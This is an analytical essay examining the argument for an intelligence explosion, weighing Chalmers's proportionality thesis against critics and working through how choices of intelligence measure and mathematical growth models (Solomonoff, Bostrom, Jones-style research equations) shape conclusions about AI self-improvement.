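Chalmers responds to the objection that intelligence may have an upper limit by saying it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached it. This is a good reason to expect some room above the human level, but the premise requires room for a hundredfold increase. A limit at ten times the human level would be far above us, yet gains of 10 per cent per generation would reach it after about 24 generations, about half the number needed for a hundredfold increase.

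AI designers might also get stuck on a local peak somewhere above the human level. Chalmers gives two replies. First, designs can vary in so many ways that there are probably many paths upward. Second, designers need not move in small steps, since they can notice a promising design some distance away and go straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping". The first reply seems fairly strong. The second partly assumes what it is supposed to support, because spotting a distant design that works takes design ability, and the dispute is about whether that ability keeps growing.

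Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of these structural obstacles, which would mean that no suitable ability can amplify itself. The commentators in the 2012 symposium mostly didn't discuss it, and Chalmers, replying to 26 contributions, was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander may have come closest. According to Awret's summary, he argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity, but Chalmers's reply to him deals with other points.

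### Could a designer fail to beat itself at all?

Several critics have tried to show that a machine could never design a better machine, or could never do so repeatedly, which is a stronger claim than diminishing returns.

Aleksander also held that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds to design a system more intelligent than themselves. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can't create a machine of a more powerful computational class, so ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers answers that systems in the same computational class can differ in intelligence. If mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the ordinary class, it contains an enormous range of intelligence, and nothing suggests that people are near the top.

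McDermott tried a different proof. Computer scientists widely believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that for some problems a computer can check an answer quickly but no method can find one quickly. If so, McDermott argued, no method of making AI is extendible. A forum post, *anyone have any questions for david chalmers*, points out that this standard is far too strict. It requires each improved program to quickly solve all the problems of a given size in one of the hardest classes, whereas an intelligence explosion requires only that programs come to outperform people by a wide margin. McDermott agreed with this rebuttal when shown it.

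*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) measures a system's intelligence by the computable ordinals it knows, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. If a machine designs a new machine, knows the new machine's code, and knows that all its mathematical claims are true, the designer can construct an ordinal larger than any the new machine knows. By this measure, the new machine is always less intelligent than its designer, so not even one step of an explosion is possible. The paper allows that the result might not apply to designers working together.

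The weak point is the assumption that the designer can vouch for the system it creates. The people who train today's AI systems have the code, but they can't certify that everything the systems assert is true. Chalmers similarly objects to Aleksander that machine learning and artificial evolution can produce intelligent systems that their makers don't understand.

However, this defence may weaken the proportionality thesis, on which the quality of a new system depends heavily on its designer's intelligence. Evolution produced human intelligence without having any itself. If blind search and large amounts of computation can achieve so much, the designer's intelligence may matter less. The defence shows that a designer can produce a system more intelligent than itself, but it gives no reason to think that a designer ten times as intelligent would surpass itself by as much.

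### Turing and the average person

Chalmers argues against diminishing returns by comparing Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design ability is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed "nothing of importance". If small differences in ability have such large effects, a 10 per cent increase might bring breakthroughs that make the next increase larger than 10 per cent.

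Thorstad calls this the observational argument and raises two objections. First, the comparison covers only one moment in the history of computing. Sceptics can accept that proportionality held then, because they deny only that it will keep holding through a long run of self-improvement. Second, that moment was unusually favourable to the argument. Turing worked when the field had barely begun, before anyone had used up the easiest discoveries or run short of resources. The comparison is about the first gain in the table above, and that gain is the same in every row.

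Thorstad's other objection is that the comparison conflates intelligence with design ability. The thesis is about how design ability relates to intelligence, but the example goes from a difference in design ability to a difference in the system designed. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and much worse at designing computers, which is hard to explain if design ability rises in proportion to intelligence.

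A defender could reply that some of these people had the ability but used it on other subjects, and that the thesis is about what a system can design, not what it actually designs. But then the Turing case doesn't support the thesis either, since the average person might equally have failed to invent the computer for lack of training or opportunity.

The objection about sampling is the more damaging of the two. A single comparison cannot distinguish a constant rate of gain from a falling one, however large the difference it shows. This one cannot even give a rate, because the average person's output is set at zero, which makes any invention infinitely many times better. Chalmers, though, claims only "some plausibility" for the thesis and says that there are no knockdown arguments against any of the obstacles.

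A proper test would follow a series of AI systems, each of which designed the next, and measure the gain at each step. Ord mentions AI systems that have already found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. But people still contribute to each new system, so nobody can say how much of its improvement came from its predecessor. Estimates of the returns to AI research are the nearest substitute for such a test.

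### One type of system and a limited number of steps

Chalmers's first version of the thesis covers all systems and has no end point, so it is easy to attack. He therefore falls back on the weaker requirement described earlier, which covers one type of system and a limited number of steps, such as 100. The type is defined by some property that each machine passes on to its successor. Over 100 steps, a hundredfold increase requires an average gain of a little under 5 per cent per step.

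This answers objections about what happens at infinity or in strange kinds of machine. It does much less to answer the objection from diminishing returns, because every decline of 3 per cent or more in the table keeps the total increase below a hundredfold, however many steps there are. Thorstad's demand for evidence about a long run also still applies, since the run is still long, though no longer endless.

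The inherited property is hard to find. A person with better memory or implanted computing hardware might discover further enhancements, and so on. But Chalmers expects that a biological core would eventually limit the speed of such a system and perhaps its intelligence, so enhanced brains would probably provide the first stage of an explosion at best. Systems made by one particular method may also reach a limit, and Chalmers expects later machines to need new methods. The property must then be something that systems of very different designs can share, such as "being good at finding new ways to build AI". When the property is that broad, a good record for one design is weak evidence about the others.

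The amount of hardware each generation gets may also matter. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, argues that an explosion among artificial minds with a fixed stock of computing power "seems implausible", even if they improve their algorithms. Adding computing power may not help if it goes into creating more minds, because each individual's intelligence stays bounded and Hutter sees no clear tendency for larger groups to decide more intelligently. Chalmers lists Hutter among the four contributors who wholeheartedly thought a singularity likely, so this is not a sceptic's objection. But Hutter doesn't estimate how intelligent a mind on fixed hardware could become, and if the limit is beyond a hundred times the human level, it doesn't threaten the premise.

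### Replacing intelligence with other abilities

Chalmers also reconstructs the argument with two abilities, G and H, in place of intelligence, for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. G is self-amplifying: an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is an ability that matters for its own sake, and any given level of H comes with a high enough level of G. The argument also assumes that people can create a system with more G than they have. If all this holds and there are no defeaters, both G and H explode.

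G could be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning ability. H can grow more slowly than G. If a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G, and G grows 10 per cent a generation, the series needs 73 generations instead of the 49 it would need if H grew as fast as G.

This version can answer Thorstad's complaint about sliding from one ability to another. If G is the ability to design AI systems, the argument is about design ability throughout and doesn't need the premise that intelligent people are good designers. It also answers another of Walsh's objections in *The Singularity May Be Near*, that the case for a singularity confuses the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. If G is the ability to improve AI systems, those two abilities are the same.

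Chalmers notes that the process could in principle begin below human level, with any system that can produce a better version of itself. A machine that designs AI very well but is poor at most other things could start the series before AI+ exists.

Thorstad argues that the Turing comparison no longer supports the claim once it is restated in terms of design ability, for two reasons. First, the machines Turing designed had no obvious ability to design anything. Second, Turing's achievements are themselves evidence that the gap in design ability between him and an average person was huge, and a large difference between designers that leads to a large difference between their designs is no sign of increasing returns. Today's AI systems do have some design ability, which answers the first objection, but no one has a long enough series of them to answer the second.

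The argument must also show that gains in G lead to gains in H. An explosion in design ability would be only a curiosity if no other abilities grew with it, and Chalmers accepts that how many would do so is an open question. He expects science to follow more readily than happiness. He adds that a system with high G need not have H itself, as long as it can build another system that does. For example, a brilliant programmer might lack wisdom and still build a wise machine. This helps the argument, but it assumes that someone can specify wisdom well enough to build it, which is much harder than specifying a faster program.

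So the version with G and H answers the objection about sliding but loses the only evidence Chalmers offered. It does not answer the objection about sampling, because gains in G can shrink from one generation to the next, just as gains in intelligence can.

Chalmers has a fallback if the gains run out. Even if AI systems came close to the best possible algorithms, they could still become faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project, with hundreds of geniuses, achieved in five years. Compared with such a being, he says, we would be at least like dogs compared with people, if not like mice. The example overstates what speed could do, because much of the Manhattan Project was industrial work that faster thinking could not have compressed into a second. Also, on Chalmers's own definitions, a faster machine is no more intelligent, so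 someone who rejects the proportionality thesis can accept this fallback and expect machines that are overwhelmingly more productive than people, while still denying that there will be AI++.

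## Choosing a measure of intelligence

Whether each generation of AI gains as much as the last depends on the measure of intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ works on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

A logarithmic scale turns 100 into 2, 1,000 into 3 and 10,000 into 4, so a hundredfold increase from 100 to 10,000 becomes a doubling. In the earlier series, a person scores 100 and the machines score 110, 121 and 133. On the logarithmic scale, the person scores 2 and the same machines, with the same abilities, score 2.041, 2.083 and 2.124. Each generation now adds the same amount, about 0.041, so the percentage gains shrink and the proportionality thesis is false on this scale.

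Rescaling can also create an explosion. Hutter imagines chess programs that approach perfect play in finite time. On a scale where perfect play scores 1, there is no explosion. But replacing each score I with 1/(1 − I) turns 0.9 into 10, 0.99 into 100 and perfect play into infinity. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible.

Even the definition of AI++ as a system as far above humans as humans are above mice is ambiguous in this way, because the gap could be a difference or a ratio. If a mouse scores 1 and a human 100, AI++ scores 199 if the gap is a difference and 10,000 if it is a ratio. Starting from the human score and improving by 10 per cent a generation, it takes eight generations to reach 199 and 49 to reach 10,000.

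Chalmers's remedy is to allow only measures that fit our intuitions well enough for the conclusion to really mean that there will be AI of far greater than human intelligence. A multiple such as 100 counts as AI++ only if a system at that level would reasonably count as superintelligent, which excludes Hutter's rescaled chess score. But we are much better at ranking minds by intuition than at assigning ratios to them. Nearly everyone would rank a person above a dog and a dog above a mouse, but hardly anyone has a view on whether the person is 50 or 5,000 times as intelligent as the mouse. In the formal version of the argument, Chalmers requires only that a measure rank systems correctly. He adds that one "might also" want its degrees to correspond to degrees of the ability, and claims about growth rates require this second condition.

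### Chess in points and in odds

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win. Ord points out that the rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found an average improvement of 37.6 Elo points a year. The table shows how a program improving at that rate would do against an opponent that starts out equally good and doesn't improve.

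| Years of progress | Elo points gained | Odds against the fixed opponent | Average score against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 376 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 20 | 752 | 76 to 1 | 98.7% |
| 30 | 1,128 | 661 to 1 | 99.8% |

Progress in chess is linear when measured in rating points, exponential when measured in odds (24 per cent a year), and nearly finished after twenty years when measured by score. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether this progress is best described as linear or exponential.

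The meaning of "far beyond human" also depends on the measure. In 2021 the chess program Stockfish had a rating of 3547, 665 points above world champion Magnus Carlsen's highest. Dividing one rating by the other makes Stockfish 23 per cent better, but that ratio is meaningless because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. The Elo formula instead makes Stockfish 46 times stronger, meaning that it would be expected to score about 46 points for every point Carlsen scored. Thompson and colleagues compare the gap to the one between a grandmaster and a top amateur. That gap is large, but much smaller than the one between a person and a mouse.

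So chess programs improve exponentially when measured by odds, but a hundredfold lead on that measure is fairly ordinary. It takes 800 Elo points, which programs have gained about every 21 years. Someone who uses odds to show that growth is exponential can't then assume that a hundredfold increase amounts to AI++.

### Does intelligence grow more slowly than computing power?

Thorstad argues that it does, and relies largely on the survey by Thompson and colleagues. They studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements. Thorstad infers that exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially, and that hyperbolic growth would require it to grow even faster.

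The chess and Go results don't support that inference. Ten times the computing power goes with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, which in both games means about four times the strength. Strength therefore grows roughly as computing power to the power 0.6. This is slower than computing power grows, as Thorstad says, but it is still exponential if computing power grows exponentially. Similarly, if intelligence grew as the square root of computing power, and computing power doubled every two years, intelligence would double every four. Thorstad's inference holds if returns are logarithmic, but not if they follow a power law like these. Thompson and colleagues fitted both forms to their data, and neither fits clearly better across the five areas.

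The scores in two of the other areas have a maximum. The protein-folding score runs from 0 to 100, and BP's success rate in drilling for oil can't exceed 100 per cent. Each tenfold increase in computing power raised BP's success rate by 43 percentage points, which can't happen three times in a row. No system can improve exponentially for long on such a scale, however intelligent it becomes.

Thorstad invites defenders to supply measures that show consistent exponential improvement and says that nobody has supplied a plausible one. The odds of winning at chess, which come from the survey he cites, are such a measure. But defenders need to do more than supply a measure, and the rest is harder.

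Thorstad's demand for a notion of intelligence that meets all the argument's requirements is harder to satisfy. The proportionality thesis requires a scale on which a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent can design systems at least 10 per cent better. On the same scale, a hundredfold increase must amount to superintelligence. It is easy to find a scale that meets one condition, but I know of none that anyone has shown to meet both.

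Thorstad is also right that growth in intelligence cannot be inferred directly from growth in hardware. His figure of 33 million is the factor by which the number of transistors on the best chips grew from 1972 to 2022. If computing power had grown by the same factor, and the relationship found in chess had held throughout, chess strength would have grown about 35,000-fold and ratings would have risen by about 1,800 points.

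Some outcomes are also measured in units that people already care about. The average error in three-day temperature forecasts by the US weather agency fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, and each tenfold increase in computing power removed about a third of a degree. Reporting the accuracy on a steeper scale would not make the forecast more useful to a farmer. This part of Thorstad's argument still holds for claims about what AI will do for science or the economy.

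### What a change of scale can and cannot alter

In the earlier example of super-exponential growth, a quantity goes from 1 to 2, 8, 64 and 1,024 in four years. Measured in doublings, it goes from 0 to 1, 3, 6 and 10. On this second scale, the relative growth rate falls from 200 per cent in the second year to 100 per cent in the third and 67 per cent in the fourth, so the same growth is super-exponential on one scale and slower than exponential on the other.

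By contrast, when growth is singular, for example because each doubling takes half as long as the last, the quantity and the number of doublings both pass every finite level by the same date. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without bound, so does the other. He shows that growth that is singular on one measure is singular on every similar one.

The most extreme growth claim depends least on the choice of scale. The more modest claim that AI's growth rate will keep rising has no definite meaning until someone specifies the scale, and some disputes about whether progress is exponential or super-exponential may be about units.

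A sudden speed-up also depends fairly little on the choice of measure. If progress doubles its pace on a particular date, the pace just after that date is twice the pace just before it on any smooth rescaling of the measure, so the curve still has a kink there. A gradual bend is much weaker evidence, because the right rescaling can straighten it.

Ord's result does not help when one measure has a ceiling and the other has none. Ord's example compares mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure, with reliability, the chance of completing a job without a mistake. Suppose a system makes mistakes at random. If they come an hour apart on average, it completes a one-hour job without a mistake 37 per cent of the time. Its reliability rises to 90 per cent at ten hours apart, 99 per cent at 100 hours and 99.9 per cent at 1,000 hours. If the system stops making mistakes altogether, the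 mean time between failures becomes infinite, while reliability reaches only 100 per cent.

Ord compares this to a puzzle in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates, not the black hole. An infinite mean time between failures likewise comes from the measure.

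### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known estimates. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the calculation. Researchers time human experts on tasks that take from a few seconds to many hours. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and find the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

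Forecasters rely heavily on this measure. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers it the best benchmark now available for extrapolating to very capable AI. One attraction is that hours have a true zero, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task.

But a task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard. Someone who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one, while many people who can fix a small bug in ten minutes could not write a program that takes a month. If later doublings require less new skill than earlier ones, the horizon can grow faster and faster while the underlying skill improves at a constant pace.

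The time horizon also resembles a mean time between failures, as Ord notes, and could become infinite in the same harmless way. An infinite horizon would mean that a model never fails at the kinds of task tested, however long they are. Those are mostly software tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. A model with an infinite horizon could still be worse than people at learning on the job, learning from few examples or coming up with original ideas. Other systems could also be far better at the same work, solving harder problems or using much less computing power. So a steep rise in the time horizon is decent evidence that AI can take over more software work, but poor evidence about AI++.

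### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test questions, are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many of them into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they applied to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

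score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores. This is very close to an Elo system in which the models play against benchmarks, because adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor.

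The zero and the size of the unit are both arbitrary. For example, adding the same number to every C and D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch's published index fixes both by giving the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). A future model with a score of 300 would not be twice as intelligent as GPT-5, because if Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the same model would score 200, four times GPT-5's score.

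Differences between scores are more meaningful on this scale. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but warns that other things people care about may not be linear in it. The time horizon is one of them. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models' scores rose linearly on their version of the scale, by about 0.55 units a year. By their conversion formula, that is a 7.6-fold increase in the time horizon every year, so the scale has the same problem as Elo ratings.

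They also found that the pace of progress on their scale nearly doubled around April 2024. Other researchers had found a similar speed-up in time horizons, which makes it less likely that the choice of scale produced this one. The method isn't very reliable, though, since it found speed-ups in 38 per cent of simulated histories that contained none.

A steep rise in the index would not show that AI had passed people by any particular margin, because the index had no human baseline, as *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges. Without one, nobody can mark AI+ on the index, let alone AI++. A steep rise also would not show that progress was equally fast at everything. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics,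 where computers can easily check the answers.

The formula also has an infinity, though a harmless one. A model can score exactly 100 per cent only if its capability is infinite. In practice the fitting procedure penalises extreme values, so it would give a model that got everything right a finite score for capability, but that score would be a poor guide to how far the model's ability extended beyond the tests.

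### Models of efficiency

Many recent models of an intelligence explosion avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by modelling efficiency. In the 2026 model by Davidson and others, AI can already do research as well as a person, and the quantity that grows is how much of this work a given amount of computing power can do. The amount of AI labour is then

AI labour = computing power × efficiency

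Higher efficiency means more AI researchers of the same ability, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion".

Labour is a sensible measure for many purposes because it has a natural unit, the work of one human researcher, which gives "a hundred times as much labour" a clear meaning. Ord adds that a model based on labour may give a lower bound on what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But the model can't show that they would succeed.

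Some people would count certain gains in efficiency as gains in intelligence. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On that view, a system that learns a skill from a tenth of the data is more intelligent. The definition does not cover a system that gives the same answers as before with a tenth of the computing power. Hutter doubts that a faster program with identical behaviour is more intelligent, but he also thinks a clear boundary is hard to draw, because a good algorithm can use extra computing power to make better decisions.

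Ho and colleagues provide a rough way to convert efficiency into intelligence. On their scale, capability rises with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, so each equal step in capability multiplies the computing power needed. Their central estimate is that a step as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 takes about 500 times as much computing power, or training methods 500 times as efficient. Estimates from the three model families they used range from about 190 to 6,300 times. If efficiency doubled at a steady rate, capability would grow linearly on their scale, but by their conversion formula the time horizon would grow exponentially, about fourfold for every tenfold gain in efficiency.

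The exchange rate comes from training, but the amount of AI labour depends on the cost of running a model, and the two need not improve together. The exchange rate may also not hold outside the range that Ho and colleagues studied. Ord suggests that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of system good at tasks whose results nobody has a clear way to judge. Even if the exchange rate held, one would still have to show where people and AI++ lie on the scale.

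### A checklist for choosing a measure

- **Name what grows.** It could be ability, speed, reliability, cost or the number of AI workers. A conclusion about one needs a further argument before it applies to another.
- **Look for a true zero.** Without one, "twice as intelligent" and "growing 10 per cent a year" are meaningless, though differences may still be informative.
- **Find the human level.** If nobody can place people on the scale, it can't show that AI is far beyond them.
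- **Check what happens at a perfect score.** If the measure becomes infinite when a system merely stops making mistakes, an infinity on it is no sign of unlimited intelligence.
- **Redo the calculation on a logarithmic scale.** If the conclusion changes, give a reason for preferring the original scale.
- **Keep the same measure throughout.** The scale on which growth looks exponential must also be the one on which a hundredfold gain counts as AI++ and better systems are proportionately better designers.

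## Working out the growth curve

Once we have chosen a measure, we only need an assumption about how AI progress feeds back on itself to work out a growth curve. In the speed explosion described earlier, for example, AI runs on the faster computers it designs, so doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Ord uses the same series, based on a model by Solomonoff.

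This series assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last. Much of the disagreement about growth curves is over what to assume instead.

Solomonoff's own version is less tidy. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered a computer science community made up of people and machines, and used two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the community, R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both c and x start at 1. In the first equation, the community grows by the artificial researchers that the spending buys. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set the constant A at 0.173, so that a community of the original size would double x every four years.

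Under these equations, c grows at a rate roughly proportional to c squared once it is large, and it becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive amount of spending. If each year's spending could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, this takes about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. In the 11-year case, the community reaches ten times its original size a little over a year before c becomes infinite, and a hundred times its original size six weeks before.

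Solomonoff thought the infinity showed where the equations stop working, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He said the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. It had done so because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted that for technologies nobody had discovered yet, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

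### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's model has a separate term for how hard improvement is. In *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes:

dI/dt = optimization power / recalcitrance

The left side is the speed at which a system's intelligence, I, increases. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. At first nearly all the effort comes from people, but at a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system starts to contribute more than everyone else combined.

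If recalcitrance is constant and all the effort comes from the system itself, intelligence grows in proportion to its current level, which is exponential growth. The figures that Thorstad reports, a doubling in 7.5 months and infinity at 18, come from a second scenario. Before the crossover, a constant outside effort, c, doubles the system's capacity every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the one before for the same effort, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. Bostrom then lets it continue to fall in the same way while the system adds its own effort to c:

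dI/dt = (c + I) × I

The figures are easy to check. If we measure I in units of c, so that it equals 1 at the crossover, the equation becomes

dI/dt = I(1 + I)/k

where k is 18 months divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 26 months. Intelligence then doubles after k × ln(4/3), which is 7.5 months, passes a thousand just before month 18, and becomes infinite at k × ln 2, which is exactly 18 months. So the infinity always comes one old doubling time after the crossover. If the system had been doubling every five years, it would come five years after.

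To see how much the growth curve depends on falling recalcitrance, we can start three versions of the model at the crossover with the same speed and vary only how recalcitrance changes afterward.

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | First doubling | Thousandfold increase | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 7.5 months | Just under 18 months | At 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years | Never |
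| Rises in proportion to I | 15 months | About 2,150 years | Never |

The last row is the case Benthall raised, in which growth is close to linear. The system puts all its intelligence into improving itself in every row, so feedback alone doesn't explain the 18 months. Falling recalcitrance alone doesn't explain it either, because with only the constant outside effort, capacity would keep doubling every 18 months and take 15 years to grow a thousandfold.

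### Is recalcitrance likely to be low?

Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration and expects it to fail as the system approaches physical limits, if not sooner. But he also argues that recalcitrance could well be low around the human level, and Thorstad examines five reasons for this.

Three of them describe improvements that would probably happen. After the first brain emulation, programmers could simplify it and scan more brains. A machine that understood text as well as a ten-year-old, but read enormously faster, could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Its owners could also buy more hardware. Thorstad accepts all this but sees no reason to think the gains would last long enough to produce superintelligence. Humanity as a whole already has the Library of Congress, and Bostrom expects emulations to become harder to improve once the easy gains are gone. The point about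 reading also looks weaker now than in 2014, because language models are already trained on much of the internet, which leaves less of that gain for later.

The other two reasons are that AI might be a single insight away from far surpassing people, and that a general reasoning subsystem might improve unnoticed until it overtook the specialised one doing the work. Thorstad replies that both are possible, but Bostrom gives no evidence for either, so they add little to the case for an explosion itself. That seems fair, because either event would explain only one jump, and the expansion premise might need dozens of further improvements after it.

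Thorstad also criticises Bostrom's use of history. Bostrom says that doubling every 18 months with constant effort is roughly in line with Moore's law and software progress. But economists estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware rose, and that that of intelligence must have risen more, since intelligence grows more slowly. In that case, Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

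The effort certainly increased, but the conclusion about hardware doesn't follow, because recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is effort per unit of improvement and the 18-fold increase is in effort per doubling. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. The late doublings therefore added millions of times as many transistors as the early ones, with 18 times the effort. Effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000, which is not far from what Bostrom assumed.

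Thorstad's argument therefore depends on how intelligence relates to hardware. If intelligence grows with the logarithm of the number of transistors, every doubling adds the same amount of intelligence, and recalcitrance rose 18-fold. If it grows as the number of transistors to the power 0.6, as chess strength does with computing power, recalcitrance still fell more than 400-fold. The two sides disagree partly about which measure to use.

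Yudkowsky frames the problem in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking a system can do after using its thinking to get better algorithms or more hardware. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to 0.9 further ones on average, the process stops after an average of ten improvements, including the first. If each leads to 1.1, the process continues without end. This tests whether the process keeps going, but it leaves out how long each improvement takes.

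### The standard model

Most recent models come from economics. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, uses a toy model to show the main idea. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month. After enough papers, software efficiency doubles, and the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The first doubling needs two papers and there is only one researcher, so it takes two months. The pace after that depends on how many papers the later doublings need. The first row of the table is the series from the start of this section, with months in place of years.

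| Papers needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first four doublings (months) | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 months |
| 1.5 times as many | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 8 months |
| Twice as many | 2, 2, 2, 2 | No finite time |
| Three times as many | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | No finite time |

Progress can therefore speed up even when each improvement is harder to find than the last. The number of researchers doubles each time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, as long as it requires less than twice as much work.

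The full model uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how human researchers produce technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- **A** is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, and **dA/dt** is how fast it increases.
- **L** is the amount of research labour.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is. It has nothing to do with the δ in Chalmers's induction.
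- **λ** (lambda) is how much extra researchers help. At 1, doubling the researchers doubles progress. At 0.5, it raises progress by only 41 per cent, because they duplicate each other's work. Economists call this stepping on toes.
- **β** (beta) is how quickly improvements become harder to find, which economists call fishing out. At 0, the same research effort always produces the same percentage gain. At 1, with λ also at 1, effort has to double every time A doubles just to keep the percentage gain steady.

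If L is constant and β is above 0, growth is slower than exponential. Automation changes this because AI supplies the labour. As in the earlier discussion of efficiency, AI labour is computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency, so L = CA. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, everything in front of the last term is a constant, so the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^p, where the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. Feedback raises the exponent by λ, and the growing difficulty of research lowers it by β. Growth is slower than exponential if p is below 1, exponential if p equals 1, and hyperbolic if p is above 1.

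Researchers usually estimate a different number, the returns to research, r. This is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. In Jones's equation the percentage growth rate of A is δL^λ/A^β. If research labour grows steadily, that rate can settle down only if A grows λ/β times as fast as L, so r = λ/β. A little rearranging gives

p = 1 + β(r − 1)

Since β is positive, p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1, so either number shows whether growth accelerates. But r alone doesn't determine how sharply it accelerates. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5. If λ and β are both half as large, r is still 2, but p is only 1.25. The two numbers are easy to confuse, and Ord uses the letter r for the exponent we call p.

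The next table shows how A grows under different exponents. In every row, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year.

| Growth exponent p | Time to a thousandfold increase | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 14 years | Never |
| 1 | 10 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 7.2 years | After 14.4 years |
| 1.5 | 2.8 years | After 2.9 years |
| 2 | 1.4 years | After 1.4 years |

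In theory, growth slows down for ever with an exponent of 0.9 and reaches infinity with an exponent of 1.1. But a thousandfold increase takes 14 years with the first and seven with the second. The expansion premise allows decades, so an exponent slightly below 1 would satisfy it on a suitable measure of intelligence.

The starting speed also matters a lot. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so progress slows from the start, but efficiency still grows about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r were 3 and the first doubling still took a month, each doubling would take 37 per cent less time than the last, and any number of doublings would fit into less than three months.

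### Super-exponential but never infinite

In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this comes from raising A to a power, a choice economists make largely for convenience. A more general model is dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function of A.

Growth is super-exponential if f(A)/A, the relative growth rate, eventually passes every fixed level as A increases. Singular growth has a stricter requirement. The time it takes to climb a small step is the size of the step divided by the speed at that point, so the time to climb all the way up is the sum of all those times:

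t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

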